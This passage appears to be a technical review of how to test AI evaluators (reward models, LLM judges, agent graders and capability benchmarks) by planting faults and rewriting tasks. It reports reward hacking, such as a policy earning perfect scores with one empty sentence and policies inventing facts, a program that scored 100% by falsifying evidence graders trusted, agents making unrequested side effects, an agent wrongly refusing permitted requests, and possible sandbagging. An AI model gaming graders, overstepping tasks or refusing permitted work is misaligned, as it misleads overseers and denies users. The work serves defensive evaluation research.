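Some of these failures may be correct behavior. If a question is in English and both answers are in another language, both answers are poor, and a smaller gap between their scores could be correct. This reasoning doesn't justify the synonym failures, unless the synonyms were bad. The test also misses some violations because it counts only losses of confidence. One Skywork model became more confident when the answers had a more elaborate layout. The effect size was 0.49, about as large as the translation effect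 in many of the failing models, but the test counts it as a pass.

### Joining texts together

A harm classifier often has to score a whole conversation instead of a single answer. Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, a study from IBM, derived relations from this. If S(P, R) is the harm score of a prompt P and a response R, and + joins texts end to end, then:

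- repeating an exchange should not change its score, so S(P + P, R + R) = S(P, R);
- if S(P₁, R₁) and S(P₂, R₂) are both high, S(P₁ + P₂, R₁ + R₂) should be high, and likewise for low scores;
- order should not matter, so S(P₁ + P₂, R₁ + R₂) = S(P₂ + P₁, R₂ + R₁).

None of these needs a human label. The researchers collected a small model's responses to 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and tested two reward models and two LLM judges on them. Each scorer broke at least one relation. The reward models gave lower scores the more often a text was repeated. The judge built on GPT-3.5 ignored repetition, but when the researchers joined four exchanges that it had scored as unsafe, it rated the result safe in 203 of 1,000 cases. GPT-4o did so in only 2. (All 1,000 combinations came from 50 exchanges, so they are far from independent.)

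GPT-4o's weakness was its sensitivity to the order of the exchanges. It rated about 80% of sixteen-exchange lists safe when the safest exchanges came first, about 40% when the order was random, and 1% when the most harmful came first.

The random order looks like a neutral baseline, but it probably isn't one. Harm does not average out, since a list with one recipe for a nerve agent and fifteen polite refusals is still harmful. A stricter relation is

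S(joined text) ≥ max(S(P₁, R₁), …, S(Pₙ, Rₙ)) − ε.

When the worst exchange came first, GPT-4o rated only 1% of the lists safe, so nearly all of them must have contained something it could recognise as harmful. Most of the 40% were therefore misses too. Both judges are old, but anyone can rerun these tests on a current classifier with data they already have.

### Planting errors in answers

The relation for factual errors leads to mutation testing. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) provides an early example, a set of altered answers called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then added errors to its own answers in 22 ways, such as changing a date, reversing a fact or using the wrong formula. Graduate students checked every altered answer. The set contains 1,884 mutants and 516 control cases, mostly paraphrases,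 that deserved no penalty.

The judges missed more than half of the errors on average. For GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the results on factual errors were:

| Instructions to the judge | Errors missed | Controls left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, then score | 54% | 71% |
| The same, with a grading rubric | 73% | 96% |
| Compare with a correct reference answer | 11% | 63% |

From the misses alone, the rubric seems to make the judge worse. The controls suggest that it mainly made the judge less willing to change a score for any reason. Using the formula from the first section, (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f), an unchanged score is equally informative with and without the rubric: 0.54 ÷ 0.71 and 0.73 ÷ 0.96 are both 0.76. But a changed score means much more with the rubric. It was about 7 times as common for errors as for controls, against 1.6 times without. (The comparison is rough because the controls came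 from all kinds of prompts, not just factual ones.)

The reference answer helped a great deal, but one is rarely available when judges are used in practice. It also produced the most misleading score in the study. With a reference, Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of the factual errors, but it marked down nearly everything and gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless controls.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven results for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, rather than only the whole, from 0 to 1. Rephrasing a solution changed the scores of two such models, from Qwen and Skywork, by an average of 0.01 and 0.02 respectively. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it lowered their scores by 0.85 and 0.45. Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered them by 0.78 and 0.15. Both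 models therefore pass the paraphrase relation easily, but the Skywork model barely detects unfounded assumptions.

*HARVE* (2026) presents 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one altered to exploit a reward model, covering 13 kinds of exploit. All eight reward models tested were reasonable judges in some categories and failed badly in others. The paper also proposes a repair that needs no training. A reward model's last step multiplies its internal activity by a list of weights, w, to produce the score. *HARVE* finds directions u₁, u₂, … in that activity that separate exploitative answers from good ones, and removes them from the weights:

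w′ = w − (w · u₁)u₁ − (w · u₂)u₂ − …

(assuming the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other). Activity along those directions then no longer affects the score. The repair improved results on the exploits and kept the models' general accuracy, but a tester should still check it on exploits that were not used to find the directions.

### Whether passing predicts less reward hacking

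Developers care about these tests mainly because of reward hacking, in which the model being trained (the policy) raises its score without giving better answers. A reward model's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of reward hacking. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models' reported results did not correlate with the performance of the policies trained on them.

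There is some evidence that metamorphic tests do better. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a 2023 study found that inconsistent reward models led to worse results after training. Zang and colleagues took five reward models that had done well in their audit and five that had done badly, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on data altered in the same ways as in the audit. The worse a reward model's audit result, the more often the policy trained on altered data lost to the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. However, choosing models from the two extremes inflates the correlation, and the experiment measured robustness to the changes used in the audit, not reward hacking.

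Tiwari and colleagues tested directly for reward hacking and found that passing the paraphrase relation did not prevent it. They trained a small policy on competition maths problems with the process reward models as the only source of reward. The Qwen model, which had been robust to rephrasing and had caught most of the planted faults, gave the policy a perfect score within 100 training steps, while the policy's accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single error-free sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. A mutation operator that deletes the whole solution and keeps the introduction might have exposed this flaw before training.

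With a smaller Skywork model, the score rose above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The researchers then used the paraphrase relation to measure how much of the gain came from style. On new problems, the policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, against 0.246 before training. After rephrasing, they scored 0.472, so style accounted for (0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246), or 43%, of the gain. A larger Skywork model's scores had barely changed when the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions. The two models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that testers should repeat the test on what the policy writes during training. The problems were also too hard for such a small policy, so it had little chance to raise its score by solving them correctly.

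#### Faults that pay

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* shows why a mutation score alone may not predict hacking. In it, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two reward models with the same accuracy, 79.8%, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on the Llama reward model did so in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

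The scores on faulty answers explain much of this difference. Before training, the Qwen scorer rated invented details above honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on the two policies' answers. Neither scorer penalised agreement with a user's wrong suggestion or consistently rewarded it, and that habit did not grow. Wang and colleagues conclude that training increases the faults a reward model rewards, while faults it merely fails to detect persist.

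A mutation score counts a mutant as a survivor whether the reward model scores it about the same as the original or higher. The tester should therefore report separately how often each mutation operator lowers the reward, leaves it about the same, and raises it. Mutations that raise the reward are the most likely to appear in a trained policy's outputs.

The study also measured how much credit a scorer gives for a feature, such as headings, by deleting every instance of it and leaving all other words in place. Not every such feature was padding, since two stronger reward models, used as the standard of quality, usually gave more credit for closing summaries than the scorers under test did.

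#### Forecasting the effect of a change

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much of the same team, used deletion tests to predict the results of training. The team altered a reward model to give more or less reward for headings, lists and other features, and finalized its forecasts before 54 runs of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a policy on a reward model. The deletion tests predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting policies, but they explained only 50% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length.

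One reason is that features interact. Deleting headings and bold type lowered the original model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Tests that make one change at a time miss this interaction. Length is also a problem because nobody can delete it while keeping the content, and the deletion tests explained only 7% of its change.

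A different calculation explained 82% overall. The tester samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and the new reward model. The predicted change in a feature f is then

change in f ≈ κ × Cov(f, r_new − r_old),

where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt and κ depends on the length and settings of the training. Suppose four answers have 0, 4, 8 and 12 headings, and the new model changes their scores by −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The covariance is 0.8, and because it is positive the policy should start using more headings. Nobody has to list in advance what the reward model might be paying for.

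This method also correctly ranked the altered models by how far scores would rise above real quality, but only early in training. The rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by step 200, when the order was nearly reversed. With any of three other reward models, all trained on more data, the predicted order held to the end. These results come from one small policy of 1.7 billion parameters, and the team excluded two of the eight altered models from the main analysis because answers kept growing until they hit the length limit. For longer runs, Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation partway through, using the answers the policy is writing by then.

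## Testing the graders that score AI agents

When developers train an AI agent to repair software or handle customers' requests, the reward often comes from a grader instead of a reward model. Graders also produce the scores in agent evaluations, which have three parts. The environment is the files, apps or machines the agent works in, usually a copy or a simulation. The task is the instruction, such as "refund this order if the policy allows it". The grader checks whether the agent completed the task, by running a program on the result or using an LLM judge.

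A grader can pass bad work or fail good work. If an agent truly completes a share t of its tasks, and the grader passes a share a of the bad attempts and fails a share b of the good ones, then

reported pass rate = t × (1 − b) + (1 − t) × a.

With t = 10%, a = 5% and b = 25%, the reported rate is 12%, which is close to the true 10% only because the two errors nearly cancel. More than a third of the passes are for bad work, and the grader fails a quarter of the real successes.

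In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a grader that fails correct solutions makes a model look safer than it is, and one that passes incorrect solutions exaggerates what the model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* cites both risks as a reason to examine the evaluations themselves. In training, the two kinds of error don't cancel out, because every false pass rewards a mistake and every false fail discourages a correct solution.

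### Damaging a correct solution

Many benchmarks come with a reference solution, which gives the tester something correct to damage. The procedure is:

1. Run the grader on the reference solution, which should pass, and on an attempt that does nothing, which should fail.
2. Damage the reference solution in one known way and run the grader on the result.
3. Check by some other means that the damage had an effect. If it had none, the mutant is equivalent and a pass is correct.
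4. Run the grader on correct solutions that look different from the reference. They should all pass.
5. Repeat the runs, and have a person examine every verdict that differs from the expected one.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used checks like these to decide which benchmark verdicts to trust. For coding tasks, they deleted one of the lines that the reference solution added. For customer-service tasks, they removed the last database change from an agent's run. They also deleted the graders' checks one at a time. If no test case's verdict changed, the test cases were too weak to show whether the deleted check worked.

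The fourth step is the hardest because nobody can list every correct solution. The best source of correct solutions is probably people and agents who have never seen the reference. It is also the step that matters most for graders written by AI. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write graders from the task alone, and these graders erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Even their best method agreed only moderately with the trusted verdicts on command-line tasks, with a Cohen's κ of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.79 on customer-service tasks.

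### DocOps

*DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders of a benchmark in which agents edit spreadsheets, slides and other documents. Each grader is a program that opens the finished file and checks the requested content, the underlying structure (for example, that a total is a working formula and not a typed number), and certain parts the agent should have left alone.

The researchers took 36 outputs that both a grader and a human auditor had accepted, and damaged each in five ways. The graders caught 174 of the 180 resulting violations.

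| Damage | Caught, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | 35 |
| Broken structure | 33 |
| Change to something the agent should have preserved | 34 |
| Output file deleted | 36 |
| File corrupted so that it will not open | 36 |

Deleted and unreadable files are easy to detect, so the overall figure of 97% slightly overstates how well the graders detect damage. On the other three kinds of damage, they caught 102 of 108 cases, or 94%. At least one miss was arguably not a mistake, since the mutation changed only how a worksheet was displayed, which was irrelevant to the task.

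To look for false fails as well, the auditor, a PhD student in computer science, inspected 128 of the graders' verdicts on agents' work and disagreed with six, of which three were false passes and three were false fails. In one false fail, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the grader required the file to encode the page break in a particular way. In one false pass, the agent had put the slides in the right order but had also changed their dimensions. The sample contained at least 39 passes (the 36 outputs above and the three false passes), so at most about 8% of its passes were wrong.

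### Extra changes that graders miss

The resized slides are a side effect, a change nobody asked for alongside otherwise correct work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined whether graders miss side effects in two benchmarks that developers also use for training. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as those for payments and music, and WorkArena uses real office software.

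Abrich edited correct runs by hand. Some edits left out work or changed a value, and others added an unrequested change by repeating the last action or filling in an extra field. A separate check read the stored data before the grader scored the run. Abrich also gave each grader a correct run of the wrong task, which differed from the intended task in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient.

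| Edit | AppWorld runs | Confirmed false passes | WorkArena runs | Confirmed false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The graders also rejected all 118 runs of the wrong task. They passed nine WorkArena runs that left out a field, but in each case the field's default value was already correct.

In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. A run that sent one of them twice also passed, because the grader matched each new request to an expected one but never counted the requests.

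The 6 false passes in 48 runs understate the problem. In 33 of the runs, repeating the last action made no additional recorded change, so most of those mutants were probably equivalent. The grader missed 6 of the other 15, or 40%. But those 15 runs are three variants each of five task templates, and the grader gave the same verdict on every variant of a template, so the result is closer to 2 misses in 5 independent tests than to 6 in 15.

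WorkArena's grader had a check for changes to other fields, but the check usually failed because the record of the change disappeared when the agent submitted the form. In a further experiment, the grader also ran after each field entry and caught 16 of 24 edited runs. In a test that stored the record more durably, it caught all 12 edited runs and rejected no correct ones. The original 36 runs cover only 12 fields on two forms. Abrich had planned 84 runs but could not complete valid pairs for the rest.

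Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the contrast between missing work and extra changes partly reflects where Abrich looked. However, a separate study that Abrich cites also supports the contrast. In that study, the graders of three benchmarks rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes to a correct final state, and the ten they missed were all side effects.

A rule that counts the new records fixed both affected AppWorld templates. With it, the graders rejected all six duplicates and passed the six correct runs, along with 13 older agent runs that had passed before. In one of those 13, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, and neither version of the grader flagged it. Adding checks for one side effect at a time may therefore be slow. Comparing the whole final state with the expected one would catch more side effects, but some tasks have several correct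 final states.

Three published training methods use a task set that includes the dinner payments, and all three would give the duplicate the same reward as the correct run, so they would neither discourage nor encourage the mistake. This resembles Wang and colleagues' finding with reward models that unpenalized faults persisted. Agents made this mistake in 29 of the 249 older AppWorld runs that sent a payment request, repeating the identical call, though all 29 runs failed. Abrich didn't train an agent, so nobody yet knows whether training on these graders makes duplicates more common.

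### What a judge cannot see in the reply

LLM judges are often given even less information than these programs, because many developers show them only the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what such a judge misses at a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent that always followed the rules produced the correct runs. Software then copied these runs, put one fault into each copy, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, and replayed the run so that every later result was genuine.

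The test had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. Two judges used the same 14-billion-parameter model. One read the request and the reply, and the other read every step and was told to check each one. The table shows how often each judge flagged the faults and, in brackets, how many percentage points higher this rate was than the judge's rate on the matching clean runs.

| Effect of the fault | Example | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
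|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply, right outcome | Eligibility check skipped | 43% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Same reply, wrong outcome | Wrong amount refunded | 73% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Different reply, right outcome | Promise invented | 50% (+16) | 18% (+18) |
| Different reply, wrong outcome | Agent stopped early | 100% (+66) | 96% (+96) |

(The differences leave out 49 faults whose clean runs were not in the test.)

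In the first two rows, the reply-only judge read the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one, so it could not tell them apart. It reached 73% only because it flagged clean runs too. A smaller 8-billion-parameter model used as a step judge caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs.

The larger step judge flagged none of the clean runs, but it rarely checked the reply against the facts. It flagged one of the four wordings of the invented promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. When the same model saw every step but was instructed to judge only the reply, its advantage on the first two kinds of fault fell from 100 points to 69. A developer who relies on an LLM judge therefore needs to test it with planted faults in both the steps and the reply. Mohammadi's judges are small models and the support desk is simple, so the exact rates won't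 carry over to current judges. The zeros in the first two rows will still apply, because no model can detect a difference that is absent from its input.

### Changing the agent instead

A grader can catch a fault only if at least one task reveals it. To test a whole evaluation suite, Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, left the graders unchanged and introduced seven defects into an airline customer-service agent. The defects included a deleted policy clause, a missing tool for cancelling reservations, and an inverted rule that made the agent always transfer the customer to a human.

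Yadav ran two suites on each version, one with 50 tasks written by people and one with 90 generated by a language model from the airline's policy. A suite counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. The hand-written suite detected none of the seven defects, and the generated suite detected one, the constant transfers.

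Much of this result was predictable before the agent was damaged. A defect can only lower the score on tasks that it affects and that the agent used to pass. If there are b of those in a suite of N tasks, then

largest possible drop = b ÷ N.

Only three of the 50 hand-written tasks both needed the cancellation tool and had passed with it, so removing the tool could lower the score by at most 6 percentage points. All three failed without it, but results on other tasks also changed from run to run, and the total rose from 25 passes to 27 despite the loss of the tool.

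Scoring only the seven tasks that involve the tool gives a drop of 43 points, but that figure is unreliable. In three more runs of each task, the undamaged agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts. The damaged agent passed none, so the drop would be 14 points.

No scenario in the generated suite tested the deleted clause, a rule about cancelling within 24 hours. On the 13 hand-written tasks that did involve it, deleting the clause raised the agent's pass rate by 31 points, because the original agent had been applying the rule too broadly and refusing requests it should have granted. Testers therefore can't assume that every planted defect lowers the score.

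The agent that always transferred customers exposed a weakness in the graders too. Sometimes the right outcome is to change nothing, and a program that checks the database can't distinguish a correct refusal from an agent that has given up. The generated suite's pass rate fell by 7 points under program-only grading, with an interval that included zero, and by 22 points under an LLM judge that read the conversations. Yadav describes the overall agreement between the judge and the programs as modest, so a suite's score can depend heavily on which one is used. The same model served as the agent, the customer and the judge, so the three may share blind spots. The study is a pilot, with one example of each defect and mostly single runs.

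*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) also found gaps in coverage, in a larger experiment with 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent systems. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 72% of the mutants by changes in which tools and agents the system used. The figure was 56% when detection required a forbidden tool call. The suites did worst when a mutation deleted a restriction, detecting 19% to 28% of those mutants. This gap is less serious because the tool remained unavailable to the agent even after the deletion.

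### Faults that evaluators found in use

SWE-bench Pro takes coding tasks from real software projects and runs hidden tests on the agent's code. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

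An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and this review found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). The main faults were tests that demanded details the prompt never mentioned, tests that checked too little, prompts that left out requirements, and misleading prompts. Because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Unsolvable tasks are a narrower category than broken ones, because a task with weak tests is broken but easy to pass.

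The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks sound. If they are right, a model with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Weak tests were the most common complaint for only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, so on at least another 5%, the model's code passed the tests despite some other fault in the task, such as an unstated requirement. The model may have guessed what the tests required, or the original code may have been in its training data.

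Human review did not remove all the faults from SWE-bench. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and discarded 68.3%. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks chosen from the remainder still had tests that accepted wrong code. Du and colleagues used mutants to expose similar gaps in KernelBench without anyone having to read the tests. A more serious fault affected SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks, whose graders relied on results from an environment that the agent could alter. A program that exploited this scored 100% on all three without solving any tasks.

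Even when the grader is right, an error in setting up the test environment can make the results misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They still had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The runs are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

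Each of these faults calls for a different test case.

| Fault | Case that would expose it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | A correct solution with different names and structure | Pass |
| Missing or misleading instructions | A solution that does what the prompt says, by someone who has not seen the tests | Pass |
| Tests check too little | The reference solution with one part removed | Fail |
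| Grader trusts evidence that the agent can alter | A run that does no work and falsifies the evidence | Fail |
| Environment gives extra access | A forbidden connection that the tester opens on purpose | The setup check reports it |

The first two cases contain no planted fault, so a tester who only planted faults in reference solutions would have missed the tasks whose graders rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make a model look less capable than it is.

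The last case tests a setup check, which can be a short program that runs from the model's starting position and tries to reach everything the design puts off limits. Expert review of the design can't replace this check, because the running system can depart from a sound design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the network with a security firm and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In the next version, the institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Comparing the results would show how much difference the extra access makes.

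## Testing capability evaluations by rewriting their tasks

An evaluation can give a misleading score even if its grader is correct and its environment is sound. Many hacking challenges come from public competitions, and people post the solutions online. A model that read a solution in training may repeat it without being able to work it out. Rewriting the task is one way to check for this. If the new version takes the same skill and effort to solve, an evaluation that measures the underlying ability should give about the same score on both versions.

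This is an invariance relation between tasks. When the score falls by more than the noise tolerance ε, either the evaluation depends on something other than the intended ability or the rewriting made the task harder. If the rewriting made the task harder, the relation is false and the evaluation may be fine. (A score can also rise, for instance if a model had been sandbagging on a benchmark that it recognised.)

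### Families of hacking challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver gets a program, file or system with a deliberate weakness and must exploit it to recover a secret string, the flag. One challenge in Cybench, a benchmark of such tasks, supplies a short encryption program and its output. This is a simplified version:

```
def encrypt(message):
    result = ''
    for i, letter in enumerate(message):
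        result += chr((ord(letter) - 65 + i) % 26 + 65)
    return result
```

The program moves each letter forward by its position, counting from 0, so "FLAG" becomes "FMCJ". A solver who has only the code and "FMCJ" must work out the rule and reverse it.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, present Evolve-CTF, software that turns one challenge written in Python into a family of 24 versions. It has three kinds of rewriting:

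- renaming the variables, functions and classes;
- inserting loops that never run, conditions that are never true, functions that nothing calls, misleading comments, or a smaller amount of all four;
- obfuscating the result with a separate program, PyObfuscator, which renames everything, encrypts pieces of text and compresses the code.

There are six choices for the inserted material, counting "none", and each can go with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. With renaming and an inserted loop, the example might become:

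```
def harbour(q7):
    zz = ''
    for k, w in enumerate(q7):
        while len(q7) < 0:
            zz = zz[::-1] + w
        zz += chr((ord(w) - 65 + k) % 26 + 65)
    return zz
```

A length can't be negative, so the `while` loop never runs and "FLAG" still becomes "FMCJ". The conditions that Evolve-CTF generates can be much harder to work out.

Evolve-CTF also runs a known solution, a script that recovers the flag, on the versions it generates. Honarvar and colleagues left out challenges that had no working script. This check confirms that the original method still recovers the flag, but not that the challenge is equally hard. A script that shifts each letter of "FMCJ" back by its position will work however unreadable the encryption program becomes, because it doesn't use the program's code.

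### How the scores changed

The experiment used 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from the InterCode-CTF benchmark. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that models could already solve, since rewriting a task that every model fails would reveal nothing. They tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four also ran with a high-reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run. This made 24,960 runs in total, or 1,040 for each figure in this table of success rates.

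| Inserted material | No other change | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditions | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Adding one kind of unused code lowered the models' scores by 3 to 10 percentage points. Combining all four kinds lowered them by 34 points, twice the sum of the four separate drops, even though the combined version contains about as much added code as a version with only one kind.

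Three of the InterCode challenges raise every figure in the table. They require the solver only to run the supplied script, perhaps with some input, and the instructions suggest doing so. Nearly all the models solved every version, often without trying to undo the obfuscation. If the success rate on these three was 100%, they contribute 3 ÷ 16, or 18.75 points, to each average. The rate on the other 13 challenges with obfuscation alone was then

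(28.4 − 18.75) ÷ (100 − 18.75) ≈ 12%.

Honarvar and colleagues suggest dropping the three from evaluations because they no longer distinguish one model from another. The unaltered versions of the other 13 barely distinguish the models either, with a success rate of about 98%. The rewritten versions do, and Gemini 3 Pro did best on them, but the differences partly reflect how well each model copes with messy code on a limited budget.

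### Added difficulty

Most of the large drops probably occurred because the models had to do more work and ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens caused 97.9% of all failures, while submitting three wrong flags caused only 1.1%. The models ran 4,440 commands on the original challenges and 4,535 on the renamed ones, but 8,776 on those with all four insertions. Much of the increase came from commands that search a file for a word or print a few lines of it, as the models looked for the relevant code.

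An obfuscated challenge also requires a skill that the original did not. In two runs on the same obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it. One script worked, and the model then solved the challenge fairly easily. The other contained a syntax error, and the model used up much of its budget before correcting it. Its failure in that run is only weak evidence that it had relied on memory or surface cues.

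So the invariance relation does not hold for the obfuscated versions. Honarvar and colleagues themselves describe the versions in a family as equivalent in meaning but very different in difficulty. A tester could measure the effect of the token budget by repeating the failed runs with a larger one, say a million tokens. If the score recovered, the model had needed more tokens rather than a different ability. Honarvar and colleagues did not try this because of the cost. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a drop in score that a larger budget would remove is little reassurance, since an attacker may be willing to pay for the extra tokens.

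### Separating memory from difficulty

Evolve-CTF arranges each family as a tree, where every version differs from its parent by one change. Comparing a version's score with its parent's shows how much that change mattered but doesn't by itself explain why. The most useful comparisons therefore involve changes that affect only one possible cause.

Renaming comes closest to this, because it removes familiar names without giving the model more code to read. It lowered the score on the original challenges by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the models did not depend on recognising names. But it lowered the score by 7.3 points after loops had been inserted, and by 8.3 points after all four insertions, probably because meaningful names help a model tell the real code from the unused code.

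The obfuscated versions are a control for these comparisons, because PyObfuscator renames everything anyway and renaming beforehand should make no difference. In the six pairs, the score changed by between −1.4 and +1.6 points, which roughly indicates the size of ε. The 0.7-point drop is within that range and the drops of 7 and 8 points are well outside it, although chance variation is probably somewhat larger when scores are near 50%.

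Even a perfect result on renaming would not rule out memorisation. Evolve-CTF changes the code but not the flag, so a model that had memorised the flag could still submit it. Changing the flag as well would prevent this.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked directly for memorised flags. Their challenges involve reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. They gave models only a challenge's description, with no files or tools, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for two of the 27 challenges (7.4%) from picoCTF, a competition for school students. No model produced a complete flag for any challenge in the harder NYU-CTF set.

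They then renamed the challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, and reran each model on those it had already solved.

| Model | Largest drop on picoCTF | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 points | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 points | 18.8 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 5 points | 30.0 points | 25.0 points |

Benkraouda and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models lean partly on surface cues. But the drops are larger on the benchmark with less sign of memorisation, and chance could explain much of this pattern. Suppose a model solves half the challenges in a set with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. If a tester keeps the ones it solves on the first attempt and runs them again unchanged, the expected success rate is

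(0.9² + 0.3²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

The score falls by 25 points although the tasks have not changed. Harder sets contain more of these lucky successes, so their scores should drop more. Benkraouda and colleagues made one attempt per challenge and report no rerun of the unchanged challenges, which would have measured this effect. Evolve-CTF avoids the problem by running the originals again alongside the rewritten versions.

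Another control is to rewrite challenges that nobody has published. If rewriting lowers a model's score by 30 points on public challenges and by 25 on equally hard new ones, memory can account for only about 5 points of the drop. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, uses a simpler method. It sorts tasks into three levels of difficulty and, within each level, compares those published before and after a model's training data ended. Agents did not score consistently higher on the older tasks. Publication dates are an imperfect guide, though, because an old paper may be missing from the training data.

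Some benchmarks build task rewriting into their design. In *WeightBench* (2026), agents have to find and change things inside a neural network's weights. New releases rearrange the network's hidden units without changing its behaviour, so an agent can't reuse memorised locations. Another setting controls difficulty, for example by making the agent trace a signal through 3, 9 or up to 24 layers. Because difficulty is set separately, a tester can rearrange the units without accidentally making the task harder.

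None of these methods removes the advantage a model gets from practice on similar problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes memorising test questions from seeing many problems of the same type, which may let a model solve a new one with little reasoning. A model that has seen thousands of attacks on weak encryption will probably solve a rewritten encryption task easily. This still counts as a dangerous ability in a safety evaluation, because real systems contain familiar weaknesses too.

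### Cyber evaluations in late 2026

The models in the Evolve-CTF experiment are now about a year old, so its 28.4% is a poor guide to what current models can do with obfuscated code. The original challenges were easy even then. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes the competition site behind InterCode-CTF as being at high-school level. By July 2026, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that AI could reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges in cryptography, web hacking and attacks on compiled programs. At one competition, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three that AI did not solve were an eight-gigabyte file, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required tricking the organisers in person.

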